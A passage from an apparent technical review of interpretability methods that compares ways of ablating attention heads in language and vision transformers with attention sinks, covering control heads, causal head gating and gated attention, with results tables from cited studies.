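| Replacement | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
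|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing the median component's output with a better constant than zero removes nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect. The ranking of components also changes, which matters more for head attribution. Of the ablation methods compared, zero ablation agrees least with counterfactual ablation about which components are important. Losing the sink's part of the output would produce this result in heads, but the figures also include feed-forward blocks and don't separate heads with sinks from heads without them.

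The ablation method also changes how complete a circuit looks. To test a circuit, researchers keep a small set of connections between components and ablate all the others. With 1,000 connections kept on the same task, the best circuit under optimal ablation deviated from the full model 62 percent less than the best under mean ablation, and 88 percent less than the best under resample ablation. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual statement with a learned constant instead of random noise. Restoring five attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6 percent of the lost probability of the right answer, compared with 20.2 percent under noise.

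Part of the gain on circuits could come from the constants themselves, since gradient descent fits them to the task. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may introduce mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, although they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. They also note that the method doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every possible value of a component may convey some information to later layers.

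When a sink head's sink part is steady, the constant used in optimal ablation can reproduce it almost perfectly. Optimal ablation will then give the head no importance, even if the model would fail without the sink part. Patching between matched prompts is similar in this respect.

### The case for zero ablation

Mean ablation and optimal ablation can both miss anything a head does on every prompt in the dataset. For example, a head that emerges when a model learns to reason might write the same vector throughout every worked solution. Zero ablation would reveal its function.

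*Thinking Sparks!* relies on zero ablation for heads of this kind. It compares circuits before and after a model learns to reason and removes 5 to 10 heads at a time. Some groups appear only in the reasoning model's circuits and others only in the base model's, while a third comes from circuits for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Two models that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave these scores on two mathematics competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA):

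| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| | Reasoning | 26.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| | Base model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| | Reasoning | 53.3 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| | Base model | 53.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

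These results don't strongly support zero ablation. In the smaller model, removing the reasoning heads lowered the AIME score by the equivalent of one problem out of 30, and removing base-model heads did more damage on the other two tests. In the larger model, all three removals raised the AIME score by similar amounts. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the zeros in the fourth row, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns some points. The ablation probably left the model unable to produce usable answers. It may have removed a constant that later layers need, or damaged the sink. Position-wise mean ablation of the same heads would test both possibilities, since it preserves the heads' average output and their contribution at the BOS token.

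Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, ran zero and mean ablation on the same groups of heads. The prompts show four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and ask for the label of a fifth pair. In three Pythia models, some heads ("writers") raise the probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one, while others ("cancellers") lower it. Wang identified the groups on one set of prompts and ablated them on 500 others. For rules that depend on whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, removing the writers had these effects:

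| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy, zero ablation | Accuracy, mean ablation | Change in log-probability gap, zero | Change in log-probability gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.6% | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| Pythia-1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 63.4% | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 63.0% | −0.49 | −0.35 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both reduce the log-probability gap (the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one) on average, but they move accuracy in opposite directions. In Pythia-1B, zero-ablating the heads lowers accuracy, which makes them look vital, while mean-ablating the same heads raises it, which makes them look harmful.

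A shift towards one label could explain this. If the prompts sample digits and rules evenly and the labels have fixed meanings, the sum is divisible in about 29 percent of cases. A model that always gave the same label would then score about 29 percent with the less common label or 71 percent with the more common one. The accuracies of 31.2 and 63.4 percent are near these values. Zero ablation may therefore have removed a constant preference for one label along with the information about the rule.

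Removing cancellers widened the gap in favour of the correct label in all six combinations of model and rule family, under both zero and mean ablation. Wang also reports that writers and cancellers almost exactly offset each other in Pythia-410M on rules such as "the first digit is greater than 3", but that balance partly depends on the groups' average outputs. Removing both groups changed the gap by 0.002 under zero ablation and by −0.172 under mean ablation.

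A researcher can compare the effects of zero ablation and mean ablation. If only zero ablation has a large effect, the model depends on the head's average output, which may come from a sink or from a function common to all the prompts. Computing the average over ordinary text in which the behaviour doesn't occur helps to distinguish the two, because that average would still include the sink's part but not the function's.

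### Changing one term inside the head

The most direct test for a sink part is to remove it and leave everything else in place, so that the head's average value becomes $(1-a)\,c$. Subtracting $a\,s$ from the average just before the output matrix does this for a single head. In models whose heads share value vectors, overwriting the sink's value instead would affect every head in the group. At the first position, the head can attend only to the BOS token, so the sink part is its whole output. Removing it there could damage the sink itself, so the test should skip that position.

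If zeroing the sink's value changes the behaviour, later layers depend on the constant that this head writes. If nothing changes, the sink value may be close to zero, or it may be sizeable but irrelevant to the behaviour. The length of $W_O s$ distinguishes these two cases. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* used sink-value zeroing to separate no-op from broadcast sinks in vision transformers. It also zeroed an ordinary token's value as a control, to show how much damage comes from losing any value at all.

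The complementary test keeps the sink part and replaces the content. The replacement for $c$ can come from a matched prompt, or it can be an average over many prompts. Setting $c$ to zero is less suitable, for the same reason that zero is a poor replacement for the whole output. In the average, each position should count in proportion to $1-a$, so that positions where the head is active count most:

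$$\bar c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-a)\,c]}{\mathbb{E}[1-a]}$$

With $s$ constant, the head now writes $a\,s + (1-a)\,\bar c$. Its average output is the same as before, but unlike under mean ablation, it still varies with the sink weight:

$$r - \bar r = (a - \bar a)(s - \bar c)$$

Here $r$ is the head's average value after the replacement, and $\bar r$ and $\bar a$ are averages over the dataset. If mean ablation destroys a behaviour and content replacement doesn't, the behaviour depends on how strongly the head attends to the sink, and hardly at all on which values it reads elsewhere. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B might give this result, because it probably writes much the same vector each time an apostrophe appears and doesn't write it otherwise.

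One can also change the sink weight alone, for example by giving the head the sink weight $a'$ it has on another prompt and rescaling the other weights to match. The output then changes by $(a' - a)(s - c)$. A sink weight from a real prompt keeps the head's gate within its normal range, whereas score masking sets $a'$ to zero and may push the head into a state it never reaches on real text.

### Separating the attention pattern from the values

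Patching a head's whole output from one prompt into another combines two changes, since the head may attend to different positions and may also find different values there. If the prompts match token by token, a researcher can copy only the attention weights or only the values. Writing $A_j$ and $v_j$ for the weights and values on the original prompt, and $A'_j$ and $v'_j$ for those on the other, gives

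$$r' - r = \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\,v_j + \sum_j A_j\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

The first sum is the effect of copying the weights, the second is the effect of copying the values, and the third is nonzero only if both change. The BOS token contributes nothing to the second and third sums because its value is the same on both prompts.

In a sink head, the third sum can be the largest. Suppose a head's sink value is zero and the rest of its attention goes to a single token. On the first prompt, the sink weight is 0.95 and the token's value is 2. On the second, the sink weight is 0.20 and the value is −2. The head's output goes from 0.1 to −1.6, a change of −1.7. Copying only the values from the second prompt into the first changes the output by −0.2, because the token gets only 0.05 of the attention there. Copying only the weights changes it by +1.5, which is in the wrong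 direction. The third sum accounts for the remaining −3.0. A researcher who ran only one of these two patches would badly misjudge the head, so it is worth running both, along with the full patch.

Wang used a related test that needs no second prompt. It keeps a head's attention weights fixed and shuffles the value vectors among the positions. A head that depends on reading particular tokens should lose its effect, because its weights no longer apply to those tokens' values.

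The test helps with the cancellers because their attention pattern is misleading. Wang split each head's direct effect on the log-probability gap by the position it came from. In 20 of 27 cases, the examples and the query accounted for more of the effect than the BOS token and the format did. The attention pattern alone could suggest that the cancellers suppress the correct answer through something fixed in the format. At the last position of the prompt, they give 15 to 29 percent of their attention to the comma and space that open the prompt, compared with 4 to 17 percent for writers, and they attend less to the labels in the examples.

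The shuffle supports this result. Wang applied it to the canceller with the most negative direct effect in each of the six combinations of model and rule family. Shuffling removed 52 to 83 percent of that effect. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect shrank from −0.216 to −0.040 on one rule family and from −0.215 to −0.103 on the other. These percentages refer only to direct logit attribution.

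Shuffling attention weights over all positions would be hard to interpret for a head with a strong sink, because it gives the sink's large weight to an ordinary token's value. This can disrupt a no-op head that was writing almost nothing. Averaged over many shuffles, the output is the plain average of all the values, whatever the attention weights were. For the invented head from the first section, that average is (0.525, 1.25), nearly six times as long as the normal output of (0.126, 0.200).

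Leaving the sink's value in place and shuffling only the others avoids this problem. The invented head then writes (0.145, 0.132) on average. Its sink part is unchanged, and its content part has the usual total weight but no longer favours any token. Any change in behaviour must come from how the head distributes its attention among the tokens of the text.

### Limiting knock-on effects

Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head without changing where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes a procedure that runs the model twice on the same text. The first run leaves every head intact and records all the attention weights. The second run removes the chosen head and makes all the other heads use the recorded weights. The queries and keys of these other heads then have no influence, so the removal can affect later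 heads only through their values.

Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time from small GPT-2-style models and from Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They measured how well each model's predictions matched how long people take to read a word. Full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results. Changes in later attention patterns therefore seem to have mattered little, at least on that measure, but the comparison doesn't separate heads that affect sinks from other heads.

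If a head has a large effect under full ablation but a small one under pattern-preserving ablation, it matters mainly because it influences where later heads attend. This could be a side effect, for example if later heads leave their sinks because a constant input they usually receive is missing. It could also be the head's real function. Induction heads, for instance, use information from an earlier head about which token preceded each position to determine where to attend. Freezing the patterns would hide that earlier head's contribution, so pattern-preserving ablation should accompany full ablation, not replace it.

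Freezing attention patterns also does little to prevent distortion when removing a head that helps to build the sink. Later heads would still place most of their recorded attention on the first token, but that token would have lost the distinctive vector that gave it a small value vector. A head with a frozen sink weight of 0.95 might then write an ordinary value vector at almost every position. In vision transformers, giving a no-op sink an ordinary value vector was one of the most disruptive changes.

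A better control for sink building is to ablate the head at all positions except the first, so that it still writes its normal output at the sink. If the first token is BOS, that output carries no information specific to the text. If the effect of ablation disappears under this control, the head's contribution to the sink was responsible. Most such heads should be in the first few layers, since Kiya and colleagues could create a sink almost as well by intervening in the first three layers as in all of them.

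Sinks later in a text are harder to treat this way because they can also carry content. A full stop, for example, can be a sink and still carry information about the sentence before it, so sparing that position might leave part of the head's real function in place. Running the ablation both with and without that position would at least show whether sparing it changes the result.

### Expected results for four kinds of head

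The table below gives the expected effect on a behaviour of applying each intervention to four idealised heads. A no-op head attends almost entirely to a sink whose value vector is near zero. A constant writer attends to a sink with a sizeable value vector that later layers depend on. A content reader attends little to the sink and supplies information from the text. A sink builder affects the behaviour only through what it writes at the first position. Every text starts with a BOS token, which is the only sink.

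The table applies to a head on a particular dataset, because a real head can belong to different columns on different texts. For example, head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B is close to a no-op on prose but a content reader on code.

"Tested" marks predictions with direct experimental support. The two zero-ablation tests come from that Llama head, and the vision transformer tests come from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, where broadcast sinks stand in for constant writers. Wang's shuffle tested content replacement but measured only direct effects. All other entries follow from the decomposition and the causal mask.

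| Intervention | No-op | Constant writer | Content reader | Sink builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation at all positions | Small (tested) | Large | Large (tested) | Large |
| Position-wise mean ablation | Small | Small | Large | None |
| Removing the sink part at all positions | Small (tested in vision) | Large (tested in vision) | Small | Large |
| Replacing or shuffling the content values | Small | Small | Large (tested for direct effects) | Small |
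| Blocking attention to the sink | Large (tested in vision) | Large (tested in vision) | Small | Not applicable (the first position has no other token to attend to) |
| Pattern-preserving zero ablation | Small | Large | Large, unless it works by directing later heads | Often still large |
| Zero ablation except at the first position | Small | Large | Large | None |

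## Comparison heads, off-target tasks and held-out data

A drop in performance after ablating a head is weak evidence by itself that the head is responsible for the behaviour. Removing an arbitrary head often lowers performance slightly, and removing one that supports the sink may lower it on every task. Researchers therefore compare the drop with those caused by removing other heads, and with the drop on an unrelated task. They also need to check the result on examples that weren't used to choose the head.

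### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang examined an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and found that it didn't remove single heads. For each head, the program zeroed 64 of the 768 entries in the attention block's output. Each head has its own 64 entries until the output matrix mixes them, so every entry of the block's output can contain contributions from all 12 heads in the layer. Zeroing 64 of those entries removes part of every head's contribution. To remove one head, the program has to zero that head's entries just before the output matrix.

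Huang ran both versions on each of the 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five heads with the largest effects under one method were in the top five under the other. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again did not overlap.

The test was a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words and a full stop, then repeats the first three words, and the model should supply the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5 percent of these right. Its accuracy is 0 percent on the off-target task, which is adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

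Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when it starts near zero or near 100 percent. It cannot fall below zero, and near 100 percent it drops only when the ablation pushes the right word out of first place. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, a probability of about 44 percent. Losing another 0.41 nats would lower that to about 29 percent, and the right word could still come first.

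Huang used half of 200 copying prompts to find the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure those effects again. One control consisted of 1,000 random draws of five heads. The other consisted of 1,000 draws that took as many heads from each layer as the selected five, but never the selected heads themselves. Every effect below is the average loss of log-probability, in nats, when heads are removed one at a time:

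| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for copying minus arithmetic | 0.078 | 0.001 |

On the copying task, none of the control draws matched the selected heads in either model. This gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. But the test is easier to pass than the p-value suggests, because GPT-2's heads rank almost identically on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). The top five heads from one half will therefore beat nearly any random five on the other.

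The held-out half rules out luck as the reason these heads ranked highest, but it doesn't test whether the result extends to other prompts, since both halves use the same template and word list. Any effect of damaging the sink would also replicate on the held-out half, because the sink barely depends on the words in the prompt.

The evidence that the heads serve copying in particular is weak. The figures imply that removing a selected head from GPT-2 reduces performance on arithmetic by 0.273 nats, two thirds of the reduction on copying. In a single rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference between the tasks shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the selected heads still had a clearly larger effect on copying than both controls. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference between the tasks is clear.

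Arithmetic is also hard to interpret as a comparison task. GPT-2 gives the correct sums an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.06 percent. Changes in such a small probability may reflect how readily the model produces any number at all. An unrelated task that the model can perform would be a better control.

### Damage to the sink as an untested explanation

Four of GPT-2's five selected heads are in the first two layers: heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0 and head 3 of layer 1, counting from zero. The fifth is head 0 of layer 11. Early heads could cause damage on both tasks by weakening the sink. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), the first token's vector in GPT-2 models grows most in layer 3, from a length of about 500 to 3,600. All four early heads act before that layer.

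No measurement supports this explanation yet. Huang did not record attention to sinks or report whether the prompts began with a BOS token. Sink damage cannot explain the fifth head's effect, because layer 11 is the last layer and its heads cannot change where any later head attends. The layer-matched draws, which come mostly from the first two layers, worsen performance by only 0.051 nats on average, so if sink damage is responsible, a few particular heads must cause most of it.

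Some of the heads have other functions that could explain their broad effect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) classifies head 7 of layer 0 as a previous-token head and head 10 as a duplicate-token head, which attends to copies of the current token. Both functions could help a model continue a repeated list and could also be useful on other text.

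### Choosing comparison heads

Researchers often choose a comparison head from the same layer as the target head, because damage in an early layer can spread further than damage in a late one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, pairs each target head with a less relevant one from the same layer. In one version of its ablation, the researchers reset a head's query and key matrices to their values at the first training checkpoint. The head still contributes, but its attention is almost untrained. If it is a sink head, the reset probably removes the sink and lets through content that the sink had suppressed. A control head from the same layer would show this side effect only if it also had a sink.

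A layer may have too few non-target heads to serve as matched controls. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 "receiver heads", which focus on a few sentences of a model's reasoning, and compared them with an equal number of control heads from the same layers. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were receiver heads, so the two groups had to overlap. If 60 percent of a layer's heads were targets, the controls were the 60 percent with the lowest receiver scores, and a fifth of the layer's heads belonged to both groups.

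Comparing chosen heads with only one random set can also mislead. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied sets of 100 heads that attend to relevant parts of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They steered each set's attention towards the image region with the right answer, then towards a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases. With random heads from the same layers, the difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across draws. None of the sets chosen for their attention patterns did better than its random controls, but a set could easily have seemed better if it had been compared with a single low-scoring draw.

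Random and layer-matched controls are both chosen without regard to sinks, so in a model like Llama-3.1-8B they are mostly sink heads, which Sok and colleagues found to be individually expendable on MMLU. A head that is active on the test prompts could beat such controls on almost any task. This would show only that the head is active, not that it has a particular role in the behaviour.

### A sink-matched control

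A sink-matched control compares each target head with heads from the same layer that have similar sink scores and outputs of similar length. Matching on output length avoids comparing a no-op head with one that writes a large constant.

It is better to match heads on the ratio of their remaining weights, $1-a$, where $a$ is the sink weight, than on the difference between their sink weights. Raising the sink weight from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the weight on the text by a factor of ten, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.39 cuts it by only 13 percent. In the BLOOM models, Schallon found that most heads give the BOS token either almost none of their attention or more than 80 percent. Those heads are easy to sort into two groups, but heads within the upper group can still differ severalfold in $1-a$.

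A head's sink score should also come from the positions where the head affects the behaviour. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified a circuit that lets a model learn a modified form of addition from examples. Many of the circuit's heads attend to the BOS token, but mostly at positions that don't matter for the task. A sink score averaged over the whole prompt could match such a head with one that is idle throughout.

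Researchers would then ablate the target heads and their matches in the same way, preferably with mean as well as zero ablation. They would measure the effects on the target task, on an unrelated task and on plain text, and record how the sink weights of later heads change. The main possibilities are:

| Target task | Unrelated task and plain text | Later sink weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
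| More damage than from matched heads | Similar damage | Unchanged | A role in the target task |
| Similar damage | Similar damage | Unchanged | Damage typical of such heads in that layer |
| More damage | More damage | Lower on all texts | Damage to the sink |
| More damage | More damage | Unchanged | A general function, or a constant that later layers need |

If later heads' sink weights change only on the target task, the head may normally control when those heads shift attention away from their sinks. That would be part of its function rather than a side effect.

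Matched control heads can be scarce. From the third layer onward, Llama-3.1-8B has only one or two heads per layer without a sink on short texts, so a target head without a sink may have no match in its own layer. With only five matched heads, the lowest possible p-value for a single target head is 1/6, so researchers would have to pool several target heads to get a lower one.

Matching heads on sink attention can also hide a real effect. If a head matters because it is one of the few active heads in its layer, comparing it only with other active heads will make it look ordinary. Layer-matched and sink-matched controls test different things, so a study should report both.

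No published study appears to have matched heads by sink score. Kadir and Sonntag come closest, comparing sets of heads with random sets matched by layer and by how much attention they give to the image. They blocked each set's attention to the image, measured the drop in the probability of the right answer, and subtracted the drop with an unrelated image. The two sets with the strongest effects scored 0.116 and 0.126, 17 to 19 standard deviations above layer-matched random sets. The effect remained when the random sets were also matched by attention to the image.

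They also tested a group of sink heads, along with other groups such as whole layers, to check for general damage. None of these groups scored above 0.025. This is unsurprising for sink heads, since blocking attention to the image changes little in a head that mostly attends elsewhere. The check shows that the measure doesn't respond to every set of heads, but it didn't test the effect of removing the sink heads' whole output.

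### A signal in the sink weight

Head 3 of layer 1, one of the five heads in Huang's audit, is a sink head that carries information. Adler and colleagues predict a head's output from its average attention between vocabulary tokens alone, which they call its mean field, and look for heads that depart from this prediction. In GPT-2 small they found five heads, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, whose output for a given token varies mainly with the token's position in the text.

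Three of these heads attend to the BOS token at 90 to 100 percent of positions. The BOS token's value vector never changes, so the position signal must come from how the attention varies. In head 3 of layer 1, position explains 99.6 percent of the variance in the sink weight, which tends to fall as the text goes on. The head multiplies a fixed vector by a number that depends on position, and its remaining attention to nearby tokens adds to the signal. The sink part of a head's output can therefore have a function in a language model, even though the BOS token has no useful content.

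Position-wise mean ablation would miss this function, because the average at each position preserves the signal. A single average over all positions would remove the signal. Using position-wise means to protect the sink can therefore make a head like this one appear to do nothing.

Adler and colleagues tested whether later layers use the signal. They found 20 directions that contain 88 percent of the variance in the five heads' combined position signal, and removed everything the heads write in those directions. They then repeated the removal with other heads and other directions:

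| Removed component | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Position directions, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| Position directions, from other heads in layer 1 | 0.0003 |
| 20 random directions | 0.0011 |

The removal changed attention mostly in layer 2 and less in deeper layers, so the heads' position signal seems to influence where layer 2 attends. Loss rose most for tokens inside numbers (by 0.028 nats) and fell slightly for word continuations (by 0.006 nats).

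However, the two controls remove much less than the main intervention. The vectors have 768 entries, so 20 random directions contain on average less than 3 percent of a vector's squared length. The other layer-1 heads write little in the position directions. Removing everything the five heads write in the position directions also removes any constant part, so losing that constant may cause some of the effect. Removing only the variation around the average would isolate the position signal.

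### Causal head gating

Testing heads one at a time can miss functions that several heads share. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts all of a model's heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 and 1 just before the output matrix. It then keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the gates to make the correct answers in a dataset as probable as possible.

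The gate of a head that doesn't affect the task could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore train the gates twice from a shared starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. The two results determine a head's label:

| Label | Gate with a push towards 1 | Gate with a push towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
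| Irrelevant | High | Low |

For a sink head, the gated output is

$$G\,r = G\,a\,s + G\,(1-a)\,c$$

The gate scales the sink part $a\,s$ and the content part $(1-a)\,c$ by the same factor, and closing it completely is zero ablation. So a facilitating sink head may supply information, provide a constant that later layers need, or help build the sink. An interfering sink head may write harmful content or a harmful constant. An irrelevant one may be idle only on that dataset, or other heads may be able to replace it. Gating the two parts separately would show which one the task needs at every position after the first.

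The labels also vary between training runs. Nam and colleagues trained the gates with ten random seeds per task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of heads with each label were:

| Task | Facilitating in all runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
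| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping circuits for a task, so a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Any label from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a sink head's role.

By Peng and colleagues' count, 93.7 percent of this model's heads have sinks on short texts, and 25.3 percent are facilitating for mathematics in every run, so at least 19 percent must belong to both groups. A sink on short texts therefore doesn't make a head irrelevant to mathematics. The heads in both groups may attend to the problem when the model solves it, or they may supply a constant that the model needs.

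A contrastive version of the method adds an off-target task and trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one dataset while destroying it on another. Closing the gate of a head that builds the sink would probably hurt performance on both datasets, so training should tend to leave that gate open.

Nam and colleagues used this version on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to separate following a written instruction from learning a task from examples. They trained the gates on five word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals. When they trained the gates to preserve learning from examples, accuracy fell only from 98 to 92 percent with examples, but from 98 to 0 percent with instructions. When they trained the gates to preserve instruction following, accuracy fell to 0 percent with examples, but also to 21 percent with instructions. The two abilities therefore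 seem to share some heads on this task, or to depend on some of the same constants.

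## Models with gates or built-in sinks

Several recent model families let a head write almost nothing without attending to a sink token. Some add a term with no value vector to the softmax denominator, and others multiply each head's output by a gate. Both changes can greatly reduce attention to the first token. Heads in these models can still be idle, but the attention map alone no longer shows when they are.

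### An extra term in the softmax denominator

The simplest change, which Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator. With $z_{ij}$ as the score after division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(z_{il})}$$

The weights can now sum to less than one. Without its BOS token, the invented head from the first section has scores of 1, 2 and 1, and its weights sum to 0.93. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave an ordinary softmax's weights unchanged, but here it lowers their sum to 0.08.

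OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned quantity. As Fu and colleagues describe it, each head has its own sink score $b$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(z_{il})}$$

The extra term works like a token with score $b$ and a value of exactly zero. If $b$ is 5, the invented head gives the three words the same weights as it did with the BOS token present, and the remaining 0.92 of the weight adds nothing to the output. Fu and colleagues also place DeepSeek-V4 in this group.

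They describe the learned score as a replacement for the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that adding a sink score of the gpt-oss type to MiniMax's model shifted most of the sink-like attention to that score in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not improve consistently, so the developers left the score out of the final design.

One possible reason is that $b$ is the same for every query. A head can use the first token's key to make its sink weight depend on the query, which a fixed score does not allow. The extra slot that Gu and colleagues tested had a learned key, so its score could vary with the query, and the sinks moved completely from the first token to that slot. But the two experiments used very different models, so they don't establish that the key caused the difference in results.

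### A gate on each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax and multiplied its result by a gate:

$$r'_i = \text{sigmoid}(W_\theta\, x_i) \odot r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised vector at the query's position, $r_i$ is the head's average of the value vectors, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. A headwise gate is one number between 0 and 1 for the whole head, while an elementwise gate has a separate number for each entry of $r_i$. The output matrix then multiplies the gated vector.

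Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Each model trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation (layer average) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Elementwise | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Headwise | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
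| Elementwise, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Elementwise, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

First-token attention nearly disappears only in the two versions that can close a single head at a single position, as one would expect if the sink serves mainly to switch heads off. The other versions lack this control. A shared gate closes all the heads of a layer together. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, so it cannot switch a head off for one query and leave it active for the next. A gate that never falls below 0.5 cannot switch a head off at all.

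The lower perplexity of gated models is weak evidence that sinks do harm. A model with the shared gate still puts 30.1 percent of its attention on the first token, yet its perplexity almost equals that of a model with the headwise gate. Normalising each head's output, with no gate, also lowered perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the non-linear step that each of these changes adds between the value and output matrices.

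### When the gate stays open

A model can have gates and still rely on sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* trained an ordinary softmax model and a gated version, each with about a million parameters and three random seeds. The gate lowered average first-token attention only from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, a difference well within the variation between seeds. After only 1,500 training steps, the gate's average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model, so it had not learned to close.

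The same gate roughly halved the largest activations, from 74.9 to 36.2. Two other models replaced most softmax layers with linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size summary. One of these models was also trained to learn how much each layer should draw on the outputs of earlier layers, instead of adding them up. With this change, its largest activations fell from 97.9 to 38.9, but first-token attention rose from 18.3 to 20.2 percent. Together with the results for the value gate of Qiu and colleagues, these results show that small activations do not imply weak sinks.

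The paper also concludes that sinks are independent of how evenly a model uses its context, but the evidence for this is poor. The paper describes the gated model as favouring answers near the end of 768-token inputs more strongly than the ungated model does, but its results table shows the reverse. The gated model's recall is 35.7 percent for answers in the first quarter of the input and 35.9 percent for those in the last, while the ungated model's is 20.6 and 35.8 percent. Neither model with linear attention learned the retrieval task.

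Sequence length and attention type both affect how to interpret a low sink score. In the ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6 percent at 96 tokens to 12.6 percent at 768, but went from about 30 to 97 times what an even spread would give. Linear attention has no weights that sum to one, so its sink score is undefined. Only 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, have attention weights to measure.

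### Gates and registers in vision transformers

Removing one kind of sink may encourage another. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* trained image models with and without the elementwise gate of Qiu and colleagues. Two further models had a "global pathway", which pools all tokens into one vector and adds it back at every position, together with a penalty that discourages attention layers from writing a shared vector themselves. The paper counted sinks per image, using the length of the sink's value vector to separate the types:

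| Model | No-op-like | Broadcast-like | All sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The paper interprets this to mean that the gate takes over silencing heads, while computation shared between tokens moves into broadcast sinks. Broadcast-like sinks also increased under the stricter definition that applies to every query, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. The loss of no-op-like sinks is less certain, because the standard model had almost none under that definition. Each row comes from a single training run.

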